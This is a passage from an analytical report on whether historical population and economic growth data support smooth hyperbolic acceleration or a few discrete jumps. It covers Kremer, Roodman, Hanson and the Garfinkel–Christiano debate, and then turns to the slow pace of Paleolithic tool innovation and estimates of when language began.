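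Kremer's regression rules out the possibility that population grew at a constant rate throughout, but it is much less useful for deciding between continuous acceleration and a few jumps. If the growth rate had jumped with farming and again with industry, and stayed steady in between, periods with more people would still have had faster growth, and the regression line would still slope upward.

### Regions separated by the sea

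Many other things changed along with population over a million years, so Kremer also compared regions. At the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the sea and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. These regions then had almost no contact for roughly 10,000 years. Kremer assumed that the larger regions had started with more people, so he expected them to have made faster progress.

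By about 1500, the regions ranked in technology as he predicted. The Old World had guns and oceangoing ships, and the Americas had farming and cities. Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians both lived by foraging, but the Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out.

If technology were unrelated to size, five regions would fall into exactly this order by chance only once in 120 tries. But a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals that people might domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate that effect from the effect of more people. People also reached the Americas much later than Africa or Eurasia. Australia and Tasmania make a cleaner comparison because their inhabitants had a common background, but they are only one pair.

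The comparison makes it more plausible that small, isolated groups progress slowly. It provides little evidence about acceleration, because Kremer ranks the regions only at the end and has no record of how fast each one progressed at different times. Even a perfect correlation between population size and technology would not show that growth rates rise in proportion to population, as the doomsday formula requires.

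### One curve or several?

Newer studies mostly find that no single hyperbola describes the last 12,000 years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plots one divided by the population against time. If k is 1, hyperbolic growth appears on this plot as a straight line that falls to zero on the singularity date. He finds such a line only between about 1700 and 2000. When extended, it reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 forecast.

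Earlier population growth followed a different course. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, it was roughly exponential, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated slowly until 1700, along a curve that would not reach infinity until 3130. Around 1700, population began to grow about four times as fast as that curve implied. If it had stayed on the curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today.

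Von Foerster and colleagues wrote in 1960 that Charlemagne, with the right equation and data, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Elizabeth I to within 110. Yakovenko's analysis undermines this claim, since in it a forecast using all the data up to 1700 would have been wrong by about 1,100 years. The date in the 2020s comes almost entirely from growth since 1700, so the earlier record adds little support to it.

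Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population between 1700 and 2000. That correlation does not show which caused the other, and few countries besides Britain burned much coal in 1700. The timing of the change is also uncertain. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) finds three hyperbolic stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BCE, from 500 to 1200 CE and from 1400 to 1950, with interruptions between them. It concludes that there was never a takeoff from stagnation. A later, similar analysis, *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), finds one stretch from 27,000 BCE to 510 CE and another from 510 onward, with a singularity in 2037. Because similar methods put the breaks in such different places, the data probably cannot locate them well.

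The singularity date also depends on the method. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, preferred 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko points out that they also tried fixing the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found that each fit with a slightly different exponent (0.88, 1.01 or 1.14). Forty years after the original forecast, the data were still consistent with dates at least twenty years apart.

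A more flexible equation can fit all of these phases. In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) make the growth rate an exponential function of population, e^(Ky)/τ, where y is population and τ is a time constant. Growth accelerates to a singularity if K is positive and slows if K is negative. They fit K = 0.072 before about 1970 and K = −0.032 afterward. With the earlier value, population would have become infinite by about 2053. The equation describes the turn around 1970 only because they change K at that point, so it cannot predict the next turn.

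Yakovenko's own forecast has a similar weakness. He modifies the hyperbola so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall is steep because he chose a curve that is nearly symmetrical around its peak. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, and its figure for 2026 is already slightly above his maximum, although he fitted his curve to World Bank data, which run a little lower. He has a better argument for why the hyperbola had to end about now. On a hyperbolic path, population takes less and less time to grow substantially, and by the late 20th century that time was approaching the length of a human life. People need decades to grow up and have children, so population growth could not have kept accelerating much further even if parents had still wanted large families.

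### How good are the early figures?

All of these studies rely on estimates of populations that nobody counted. For the period after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones, whose figures Kremer used, added up regional estimates. Many of these go back to Roman and Chinese censuses, but historians still disagree about whether the Roman totals under Augustus include women and children. For earlier periods, researchers have only archaeological and anthropological evidence. They typically estimate how much land people occupied and multiply it by the population density of foragers or early farmers in better-known times.

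Small errors in such figures can greatly change the growth rate, or even make it negative. Kremer gives 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 5 million in 5000 BCE, which implies growth of 0.0045 percent a year. If the first number were really 2 million, growth would have been about four times as fast. If it were 6 million, the population would have shrunk. His figures for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BCE are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million. These roughly double every thousand years, so they look more like points filled in along a smooth curve than four separate measurements.

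Estimates for later dates disagree as well. Kremer gives a world population of 170 million in the year 1, whereas Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million. By 1600, population had more than tripled on Kremer's figures but not quite doubled on Johansen and Sornette's, which implies average growth of about 0.07 percent a year in the first case and 0.04 percent in the second. Differences of that size determine whether growth before 1700 looks steady or accelerating.

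Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often copy one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose historical statistics are widely used by economists, drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. The economist Brad DeLong warns in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth that the estimates are roughly the same but not necessarily correct.

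Kremer argues that these problems make his test harder to pass. If someone underestimates the population in one year, growth after that year will look too fast, so random errors make small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what he predicts. McEvedy and Jones also believed that population rose after great inventions and then leveled off, so any bias in their estimates should favor jumps over his smooth acceleration. Both arguments are sound defenses of the upward slope, but they don't establish the exact shape of the curve.

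Much larger errors in the population estimates would not remove the acceleration. The average growth rate of about 0.04 percent a year up to 1700 is based on a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE. If the true starting figure were ten times as large, the average would be 0.023 percent, and if it were a tenth as large, 0.063 percent. In the 20th century, population grew by about 1.3 percent a year, at least twenty times as fast as any of these rates.

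## World economic output: smooth acceleration or a few jumps

World population stopped accelerating in the 1960s because people had fewer children, but output per person continued to rise, so world output could have kept accelerating. Roodman tested this with estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

### How Roodman built his series

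Roodman calculated world output by multiplying population by output per person. For the years from 1 CE onward, he took most of the output figures from Maddison, starting at $467 per person in 1990 dollars. For 10,000 BCE, he assumed a subsistence income of $400. He had no income estimates for the years in between, so he assumed that income rose slightly whenever population did. Income per person rises by only 17 percent over that period, while population rises 42-fold, so the early output figures add almost no evidence of acceleration beyond the population figures.

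The same assumption probably produces at least one error. In the series, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 because the Black Death reduced the population, but historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague.

Roodman's figures imply these average growth rates:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
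| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.07% | 950 years |
| 1–1700 | 0.10% | 730 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |

The historical record gives some support to both smooth acceleration and a few jumps. The growth rate of world output rose from each period to the next until 1973, as we would expect if growth accelerated smoothly. But almost all of the rise before 1700 happened in one step around 5000 BCE, and the rate then changed little for more than six thousand years.

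### Why the equation reaches infinity

Roodman's equation for the growth rate is

g = s·y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. The full model also includes a very small rate of decay and random shocks. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

With B at 0.55, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take 68, 47 and 32 years. These times form a geometric series, and infinitely many of them add up to about 315 years, at which point output would be infinite. The same thing happens for any B above zero, because each doubling is still shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. If B were 0.1, output would become infinite after about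 1,500 years. If B is exactly zero, every doubling takes 100 years and the total time has no limit.

Roodman added the random shocks because history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and because he hoped they would make infinity possible but not inevitable. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to model prices that move unpredictably from moment to moment. After fitting the model, he simulated alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one batch of twenty, one reached infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others still had not by 5000 CE.

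When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, so the shocks did not have the effect he had hoped for. He does not think output will really become infinite. The 16-year range shows only how precisely the data determine the median date, assuming the model is correct.

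The date does not depend much on the ancient figures. Roodman scaled his estimates down and then up by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, which is greatest for the earliest dates. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. Different choices of years to include gave dates between 2041 and 2073.

Recent data affect the forecast more. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the predicted singularity came only three years closer over that period, from 31 years away to 28. With De Long's output estimates, also stopped in 2000, the median date was 2022, which has already passed.

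### Where the model misses

On the simple curve, without shocks, each doubling takes about a third of the time left before the singularity. In 2019, 28 years remained until the predicted singularity in 2047, so the next doubling should take about nine years. The doubling that ended in 2019 should have taken about 13 years on this curve but took 19, so the real economy grew clearly more slowly than the curve predicts.

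To double in nine years, world output would have to grow by about 8 percent a year. In Roodman's series, it has not grown that fast in any year since 1950. The fastest growth in that period was 7.3 percent, in 1964. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7 percent, but output grew by 2.9 percent that year.

Roodman looked for such failures by fitting the model only to data from before each date, simulating many paths forward, and checking the percentile at which actual output fell. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and one would not predict the next. But in each of 1820, 1870 and 1913, output exceeded at least 90 percent of the simulations, and the four results since 1990 were all low. He concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.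 AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses De Long's estimates, also finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

The model does worse when applied to output per person. In the median simulation, world output per person reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. Average incomes barely changed for thousands of years and then rose very quickly, and it is hard to fit both periods with a single smooth equation. Starting the output series a million years ago causes the opposite problem: the fitted model then implies a 98 percent chance that economic growth never takes off.

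Roodman's statistical tests firmly reject a single constant growth rate for output over 12,000 years, but hardly anyone defends that idea. The more serious alternative to smooth acceleration is that the growth rate was roughly constant for long periods and jumped between them.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson developed this alternative in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), which describes the last two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time.

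A steadily growing sector can produce what looks like a jump. Suppose 99 percent of an economy grows by 0.1 percent a year and the other 1 percent grows by 5 percent. The whole economy grows by only about 0.15 percent, so hardly anyone would notice the new sector. After about a century it makes up half the economy, and total growth has reached 2.5 percent, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. Hanson thinks most fast-growing activities slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy, but very rarely, one transforms the economy and sets a new pace for everything else.

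He fitted two versions to 54 estimates of world output. The first adds four exponential curves. The second combines three, using a formula that allows either sudden or gradual transitions. For two curves x and y, the formula is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster-growing curve, and when a is close to zero the change is very slow.

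| Growth mode | Doubling time (three curves) | Largest from | Doubling time (four curves) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

Hanson prefers the three-curve version because he found no natural interpretation for the mode with a 58-year doubling time, which seemed only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. In his preferred version, a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, so the first was sharp and the second very slow. He suggests they differed because farmers competed with hunters for land and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

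Both versions fit closely, with average errors of less than 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. A closer fit is expected, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. But both versions overestimate recent growth. In the three-curve version, the world was still partway through its slow change to industry, and output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020. The four-curve version gives a doubling time of 15 years, but output actually took 19 years to double. The slowdown since the 1970s is therefore a problem for Hanson's model as well as Roodman's.

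### Forecasting the next mode from two transitions

Hanson estimated how fast output would double in a new growth mode by assuming that future transitions would resemble past ones. Output doubled about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, respectively. Hanson also used an earlier change, from the slow growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting societies, which gives 2.1 weeks. He called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

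The precision comes from having so few cases. Hanson assumes that the speed-up at each transition is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Even if he is right, the chance that a third draw falls between the first two is only one in three. Adding the brain transition raises the chance that the next draw falls within the observed range to one in two, but that case compares the size of animals' brains with the output of an economy. We also cannot tell from the data whether the distribution is fixed or whether there will be another draw.

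The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of model. The four-curve version fits almost as well, and the same method applied to it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years. Even a four-year doubling time would be a growth explosion, with output growing by about 19 percent a year.

The date of the next growth mode is even harder to predict. Hanson first assumed that each mode lasts a similar number of doublings of output. In the three-curve version, hunting lasted about nine doublings and farming fewer than eight. If industry had lasted as long as either, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. By 2000, output had already doubled more than nine times under industry. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

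Hanson tested his models on data that ended in 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. This is a useful check on predictions of growth within the industrial period, but it doesn't test whether the method can predict a new growth mode, because industrial growth was well under way by 1900.

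In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson thought such a transformation likely within a hundred years. He was more cautious in the abstract of a later version, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode with a doubling time of days.

### Garfinkel's challenge to smooth acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the early data do not clearly show continuous acceleration. If they did, there would be little need for separate growth modes. Garfinkel found very little evidence for what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate of total output rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century.

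Garfinkel first objects to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's output series relies on the same book for these dates. Garfinkel thinks much of the data for years before 1500 is too weak to show how growth changed.

He also found that the estimates, taken at face value, do not clearly show that population growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the same kind of equation as Roodman's to population from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The confidence interval for the exponent, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero means exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. At 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, which is almost as strong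 an acceleration as Roodman found.

The result depends on how much weight the earliest period gets. When Garfinkel weighted each observation by the length of time it covered, the exponent was above zero for most end dates he tried. This came mostly from one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, acceleration was not statistically significant until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

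Adding the modern data makes the exponent clearly positive, but Garfinkel points out that a single jump in the growth rate would have the same effect, as it would in Kremer's regression. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from a series that includes the last three centuries, so it cannot show that growth was already accelerating before then.

Garfinkel also looked at regional studies that use radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists count dated remains such as charcoal and bones from each period, and treat a larger number as a sign of a larger population. Most of the graphs show a large burst of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a long period of little growth or even decline. This looks more like separate jumps than steady acceleration. But Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for choosing between the two views.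 He was also unsure whether researchers had identified the start of intensive farming independently or inferred it from when growth took off.

### Replies from Roodman and Christiano

In a comment on the post, Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's case was against an exponent B of exactly 1, the value Kremer had found. Any B above zero leads to a singularity if the trend continues, so Roodman thinks the important question is whether B exceeds zero. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. Ruling out Kremer's value does little to weaken Roodman's own estimate, but Roodman's reply does not show that B was above zero before 1700, since Garfinkel's interval includes zero.

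The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a simpler test. In Roodman's series, output grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown equally fast over the preceding 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Since output was $78 billion in the year 1, it would have been about $6 million in 10,000 BCE, enough to support only 15,000 people at $400 each. A population that small is hard to believe, because people already lived on every continent except Antarctica by then. Christiano concluded that growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it.

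This argument is strong if the population figure for the year 1 is about right. Roodman's series uses 168 million, while Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million. If their figure replaces Roodman's for that year alone, population grew 75-fold in the ten thousand years before the year 1 and doubled in the 1,700 years after it. Growth averages about 0.04 percent a year in both periods, so the acceleration disappears. Christiano thought it quite plausible that the estimate for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two, which would be enough to prevent any conclusion about the change in growth rates.

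Even with Roodman's figures, an average over ten thousand years doesn't show when growth changed. Output grew by 0.005 percent a year before 5000 BCE and by 0.07 percent a year between then and the year 1. The second rate is not far below the 0.10 percent of the next 1,700 years. Christiano's calculation is good evidence that the growth rate rose at some point after 10,000 BCE, but it doesn't show that the rate kept rising, because a single jump when farming spread would give much the same average.

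Christiano therefore relies more on simplicity and on the later data. A model with several modes has more adjustable numbers than a single equation, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. He also thinks three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. The growth rates in the table above support him, because growth rose in several stages over more than 250 years. Hanson needed either an extra mode or an extremely slow transition to match that pattern.

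Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like two exponentials added together. Much of the population growth after 1500 was probably caused by the one-time arrival of new crops from the Americas, especially potatoes and maize. He also stressed how different farming economies were from industrial ones. Farming economies got almost all their energy from plants, as food for people and animals or as fuel, and organized research contributed almost nothing to their growth.

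Christiano pointed out that a long list of differences can count against a jump. If seven things slowed growth before 1700, they would all have to change at about the same time to produce a sudden rise. Otherwise growth would rise gradually as each one changed. Garfinkel replied that the changes may have caused one another, and gave the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Growth then paid for more invention. This account explains why several changes could happen at about the same time, though Garfinkel admitted that something about the timing remains mysterious.

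The location of the Industrial Revolution is also hard to explain if larger populations simply produce more ideas. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain, but Garfinkel says economic historians usually describe its technical progress in that period as negligible. Christiano regards a gap of a few centuries between countries as ordinary chance, and thinks China might well have industrialized later on its own. He roughly guessed that Roodman's model, starting in the year 1000, could place the Industrial Revolution 500 to 1,000 years earlier or later. With so much room for chance, neither Britain's early lead nor the 18th-century date is much evidence for or against the model.

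The economic historian Anton Howes gave another reason for caution about using output to measure the pace of invention. A new technology brings large gains at first and smaller ones as it spreads, until everyone who can use it has it. Total growth looks smooth when many such gains come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. The effect of an improvement also depends on the size of its industry. A brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most people worked in farming. World output could therefore have jumped even if invention had sped up gradually.

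Garfinkel's argument is stronger for the period before 1700, because the data cannot show a continuous acceleration and the apparent one depends on a few doubtful figures. But the data cannot rule out a continuous acceleration either. Roodman himself wrote that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". Garfinkel leaned toward a jump but considered the two views about equally plausible without better data.

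### Could growth jump again?

Even if growth rose in jumps, another jump could still come. The theory predicts a steady growth rate between jumps, so a steady rate since the last one does not show that they have ended. In Hanson's account, the next growth mode could already exist as a small, fast-growing part of the economy with almost no effect on total output. Garfinkel thought that someone who fully accepted the jumps view, and reasoned only from the fact that growth had jumped twice, should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50 percent. He did not say when it would happen.

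The likely timing of the next jump depends on whether jumps come at a constant rate per year or per doubling of economic output. Hanson's preferred model has two transitions in two million years, during which output doubled about 26 times. If jumps come at random at a constant rate per year, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 10,000. If the rate is constant per doubling, and output doubles every 20 years, the chance is about 1 in 3. Christiano favors something like the second approach, because a larger economy makes more changes per year. Two transitions are too few to show which approach is right.

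In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that even if the evidence for smooth acceleration collapsed, a good replacement forecast would still show a considerable chance of explosive growth this century. He accepts that his overall case would then be somewhat weaker, and that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. A report by Open Philanthropy makes the more modest argument that growth has risen greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

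This is a good reason not to rule out another acceleration, but it doesn't show how likely one is. The two jumps would also fit a history in which people could make only a limited number of transformative discoveries and have already made most of them. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more accelerations.

Another jump would not necessarily lead to a mathematical singularity either. Growth within each of Hanson's modes is exponential, so output stays finite even if it doubles every two weeks. For output to become infinite, the economy would have to pass through endless new modes, each much shorter than the last. Hanson doubts this could happen. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years would produce 20 doublings, a millionfold increase, in 40 years, and he expects the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

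## How slow progress was after the first tools and after language

In most accounts of economic history, the first jump in growth came with farming. By then, people and their ancestors had been making stone tools for more than three million years. Critics of the singularity argument ask why tools and language, which seem at least as important as farming, did not set off rapid progress.

### Three million years of stone tools

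*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) dates 103 innovations of the Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, which ended at about the time farming began. Each date is for the innovation's first well-established appearance, so isolated earlier finds don't count. Most of the dates below come from this paper. The date for *Homo sapiens* comes from *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, and the date for farming comes from *Becoming Human*, a 2006 lecture by the archaeologist Colin Renfrew.

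| Development | Earliest firm evidence (years ago) |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 3.3 million |
| Oldowan industry | 2.6 million |
| Acheulean industry | 1.7 million |
| Hafting (attaching stone tools to handles) | 500,000 |
| Making fire by striking or drilling | 400,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 |
| Bows and arrows | 65,000 |
| Farming | 11,000 |

These are minimum ages, and they tend to move back as archaeologists find older remains. In his 2005 lecture, Renfrew put the earliest known stone tools at about two million years ago and the origin of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years ago. Some researchers now date the first tool use to 3.4 million years ago, based on apparent cut marks on animal bones. The date for fire is also uncertain. People may have kept natural fires going long before they could light their own, but the traces are hard to tell from those of a wildfire.

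The Oldowan and the Acheulean are what archaeologists call industries, styles of toolmaking that many sites share. Oldowan toolmakers hit one stone with another to break off sharp flakes. Acheulean toolmakers also made larger tools, such as handaxes and cleavers, often by chipping a stone on both faces. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (2022), the archaeologist Jonathan Paige dates the Oldowan to between 2.8 and 1.8 million years ago and the Acheulean to between 1.8 million and roughly 500,000 years ago. On those dates, the Oldowan lasted about 1 million years and the Acheulean about 1.3 million, which is almost 120 times as long as the time since the first farms.

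Paige warns that these names cover some variety, because archaeologists have no systematic rule for where one industry ends and another begins. For example, toolmakers started using prepared cores between 1.8 million and 700,000 years ago. They shaped these stones in advance so that the next blow would remove a flake of the form they wanted.

Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, checked the dates of African Oldowan sites and found no gap long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out. The dates therefore don't suggest that progress looks slow because early toolmakers kept losing the skill and having to reinvent it, though a loss that lasted only a few centuries would not show up in such data.

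Grouping the 103 innovations by date shows how unevenly they arrived:

| Years ago | Innovations | Innovations per 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–2 million | 11 | 0.8 |
| 2 million–600,000 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 600,000–300,000 | 18 | 6 |
| 300,000–100,000 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 100,000–50,000 | 25 | 50 |
| Last 50,000 | 27 | 54 |

Innovations came about 100 times as often in the last 100,000 years as between 2 million and 600,000 years ago. This figure comes from another list of milestones, so some of the increase may come from how Colagè and d'Errico chose them. The slow early period is harder to attribute to their choices, because they set out to cover the whole Paleolithic and still found only seven innovations in those 1.4 million years.

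### Counting the steps in a tool

Archaeologists can avoid choosing milestones by measuring how complicated the tools are. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the different steps that toolmakers needed. They wanted to know when people began to depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge built up over generations until no one could have invented it alone.

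They call each step a procedural unit. Paige's earlier thesis lists 33 of them, including heating the stone, rotating it, resting it on an anvil, grinding an edge, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. Each step counts once, however often the toolmaker repeats it, so the total measures the variety of techniques, not the amount of work. Archaeologists can usually tell which steps the maker used from the marks on finished tools and waste flakes.

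The 2024 sample has 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*. The sites are in Africa, Eurasia, Greenland, Australia and New Guinea, the Pacific islands and the Americas. The sample averages one sequence for every 53,000 years, but early sequences are much rarer than late ones. Only 12 of the 56 sequences used in the thesis were more than about 800,000 years old.

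To estimate how complicated a tool could be without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault looked at tools made by other primates, stone tools made by people with no experience, and experiments in which someone strikes flakes from a stone at random. The thesis describes how chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, make brush-tipped sticks for catching termites in up to six steps, such as fraying the end and trimming the stick to length. It also describes an experiment by Moore and Perston in which a toolmaker struck flakes from randomly chosen places, with no plan beyond removing the next one. This still produced objects resembling handaxes and prepared cores, the most complicated of which took five steps.

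These comparisons gave a baseline of one to six steps. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* reports that tools took two to four steps to make from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, and about four to seven from 1.8 million to about 600,000 years ago. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives a range of 5 to 18 steps for later tools, though Scientific American gives 19 for a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that toolmakers probably relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, because only after that were tools significantly more complicated than the baseline.

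The date depends on the threshold chosen. In his thesis, Paige had put the change at about 1.8 to 2 million years ago, partly because one site from that time had a seven-step sequence, one step more than for chimpanzees' termite sticks. The chimpanzee baseline is also debatable, since a step in fraying a stick may be easier to learn than a step in shaping flint.

Experiments with beginners don't settle the question either. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that the first toolmakers could have worked out their methods on their own. But Paige cites an experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which modern people struggled to make even simple flakes efficiently without someone to copy, and did better when a teacher used gestures and speech. Both can be right, because a skill people could discover alone may still spread much faster with a teacher.

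If we take the counts at face value, complexity accelerated. The longest sequence gained one step about every 750,000 years in the earliest period, every 400,000 in the middle period, and every 55,000 after that. Even the last rate, one step in roughly 2,000 generations, is extremely slow by modern standards.

The acceleration is less certain than the slow pace of progress. Archaeologists have studied many more recent sites than old ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool. Paige tested whether the rate of accumulation changed and found that the best-supported dates for a change fell within the last million years. He warned that the result was sensitive to dating errors, measurement errors and the larger number of recent sites.

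Other researchers doubt that counting steps measures complexity properly. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* looks at how the steps depend on one another. By that measure, striking a flake involved four nested levels of action in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean, because the toolmaker by then had to prepare the surface first. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that no existing dataset adequately tests whether technology becomes more complex over time.

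Stone tools also leave out much of the later progress. In the thesis sample, the median sequence had 10 steps between about 770,000 and 12,000 years ago and 11.5 steps afterward. The later period includes farming, cities and metalworking, so a measure that rises by only 15 percent misses most of the progress.

### When did language begin?

Speech leaves no direct traces, so estimates of its age rely on indirect evidence and differ by a factor of ten. *On the antiquity of language* (Dediu and Levinson, 2013) gives the usual estimates as between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago. Many researchers who favor such recent dates think a single mutation produced modern language all at once. One reason for choosing a date near 50,000 years ago is that art, ornaments and new kinds of tools became much more common in Europe soon afterward.

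Genetic evidence suggests that language is older. Renfrew points out that every human population has language, including those whose ancestors left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and then lost contact with one another. These populations are unlikely to have evolved the capacity for language separately, so it probably existed before their ancestors left. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the earliest split between the ancestors of people alive today, which they place about 135,000 years ago.

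This is a good argument for a minimum age, but it doesn't establish how much earlier the capacity appeared. People may have had it for some time before they spoke anything like a modern language.

Dediu and Levinson prefer a much earlier date. They use evidence from linguistics, genetics, fossils and archaeology to argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech. If so, the simplest explanation is that both Neanderthals and modern humans inherited it from their common ancestor, who lived about half a million years ago.

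Colagè and d'Errico tried to date language from the teaching that each of their 103 innovations would have required. They scored ways of learning, from watching at a distance to receiving an explanation, and identified the simplest one that could pass each skill on. They also consulted specialists in the technologies. They concluded that people could explain things to one another by 600,000 years ago, perhaps by combining gestures with words, and that modern language probably emerged between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They acknowledge the difficulty of judging how hard a skill was for learners who grew up in a very different world, which their method depends on.

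Brain scans have not provided a firmer date for the origin of language. Dietrich Stout and colleagues scanned three experts making stone tools and found activity in some brain areas used for language. They inferred that toolmaking and language evolved together. In *The sapient paradox*, a review in the journal *Brain*, Donald (2009) objected that the experts were academics, who might be expected to use language in any specialized skill. Their scans could not show whether toolmakers talked 2.6 million years ago.

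The date makes a large difference to how long language existed before farming:

| Language by (years ago) | Main reason for the date | Years before farming | Compared with the time since farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Spread of art and new tools | 39,000 | 3.5 times |
| 60,000 | Migration out of Africa | 49,000 | 4.5 times |
| 135,000 | First split among living populations | 124,000 | 11 times |
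| 500,000 | Common ancestor with Neanderthals | 489,000 | 44 times |

Even if language began at the most recent date, the delay before farming would have been several times as long as all the time since then. If it began at the oldest date, language would have existed for almost half a million years before farming.

### Was there a human revolution?

The delay would look different if progress had taken off as soon as fully modern people appeared. Until the 1980s, Renfrew recalls, many anthropologists believed that something like this had happened in Europe around 40,000 years ago, when modern humans replaced the Neanderthals. The new arrivals made blades, bone tools and shell ornaments, and later painted caves. *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity* lists names researchers have given this change, including the "human revolution", the "creative explosion"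 and the "great leap forward".

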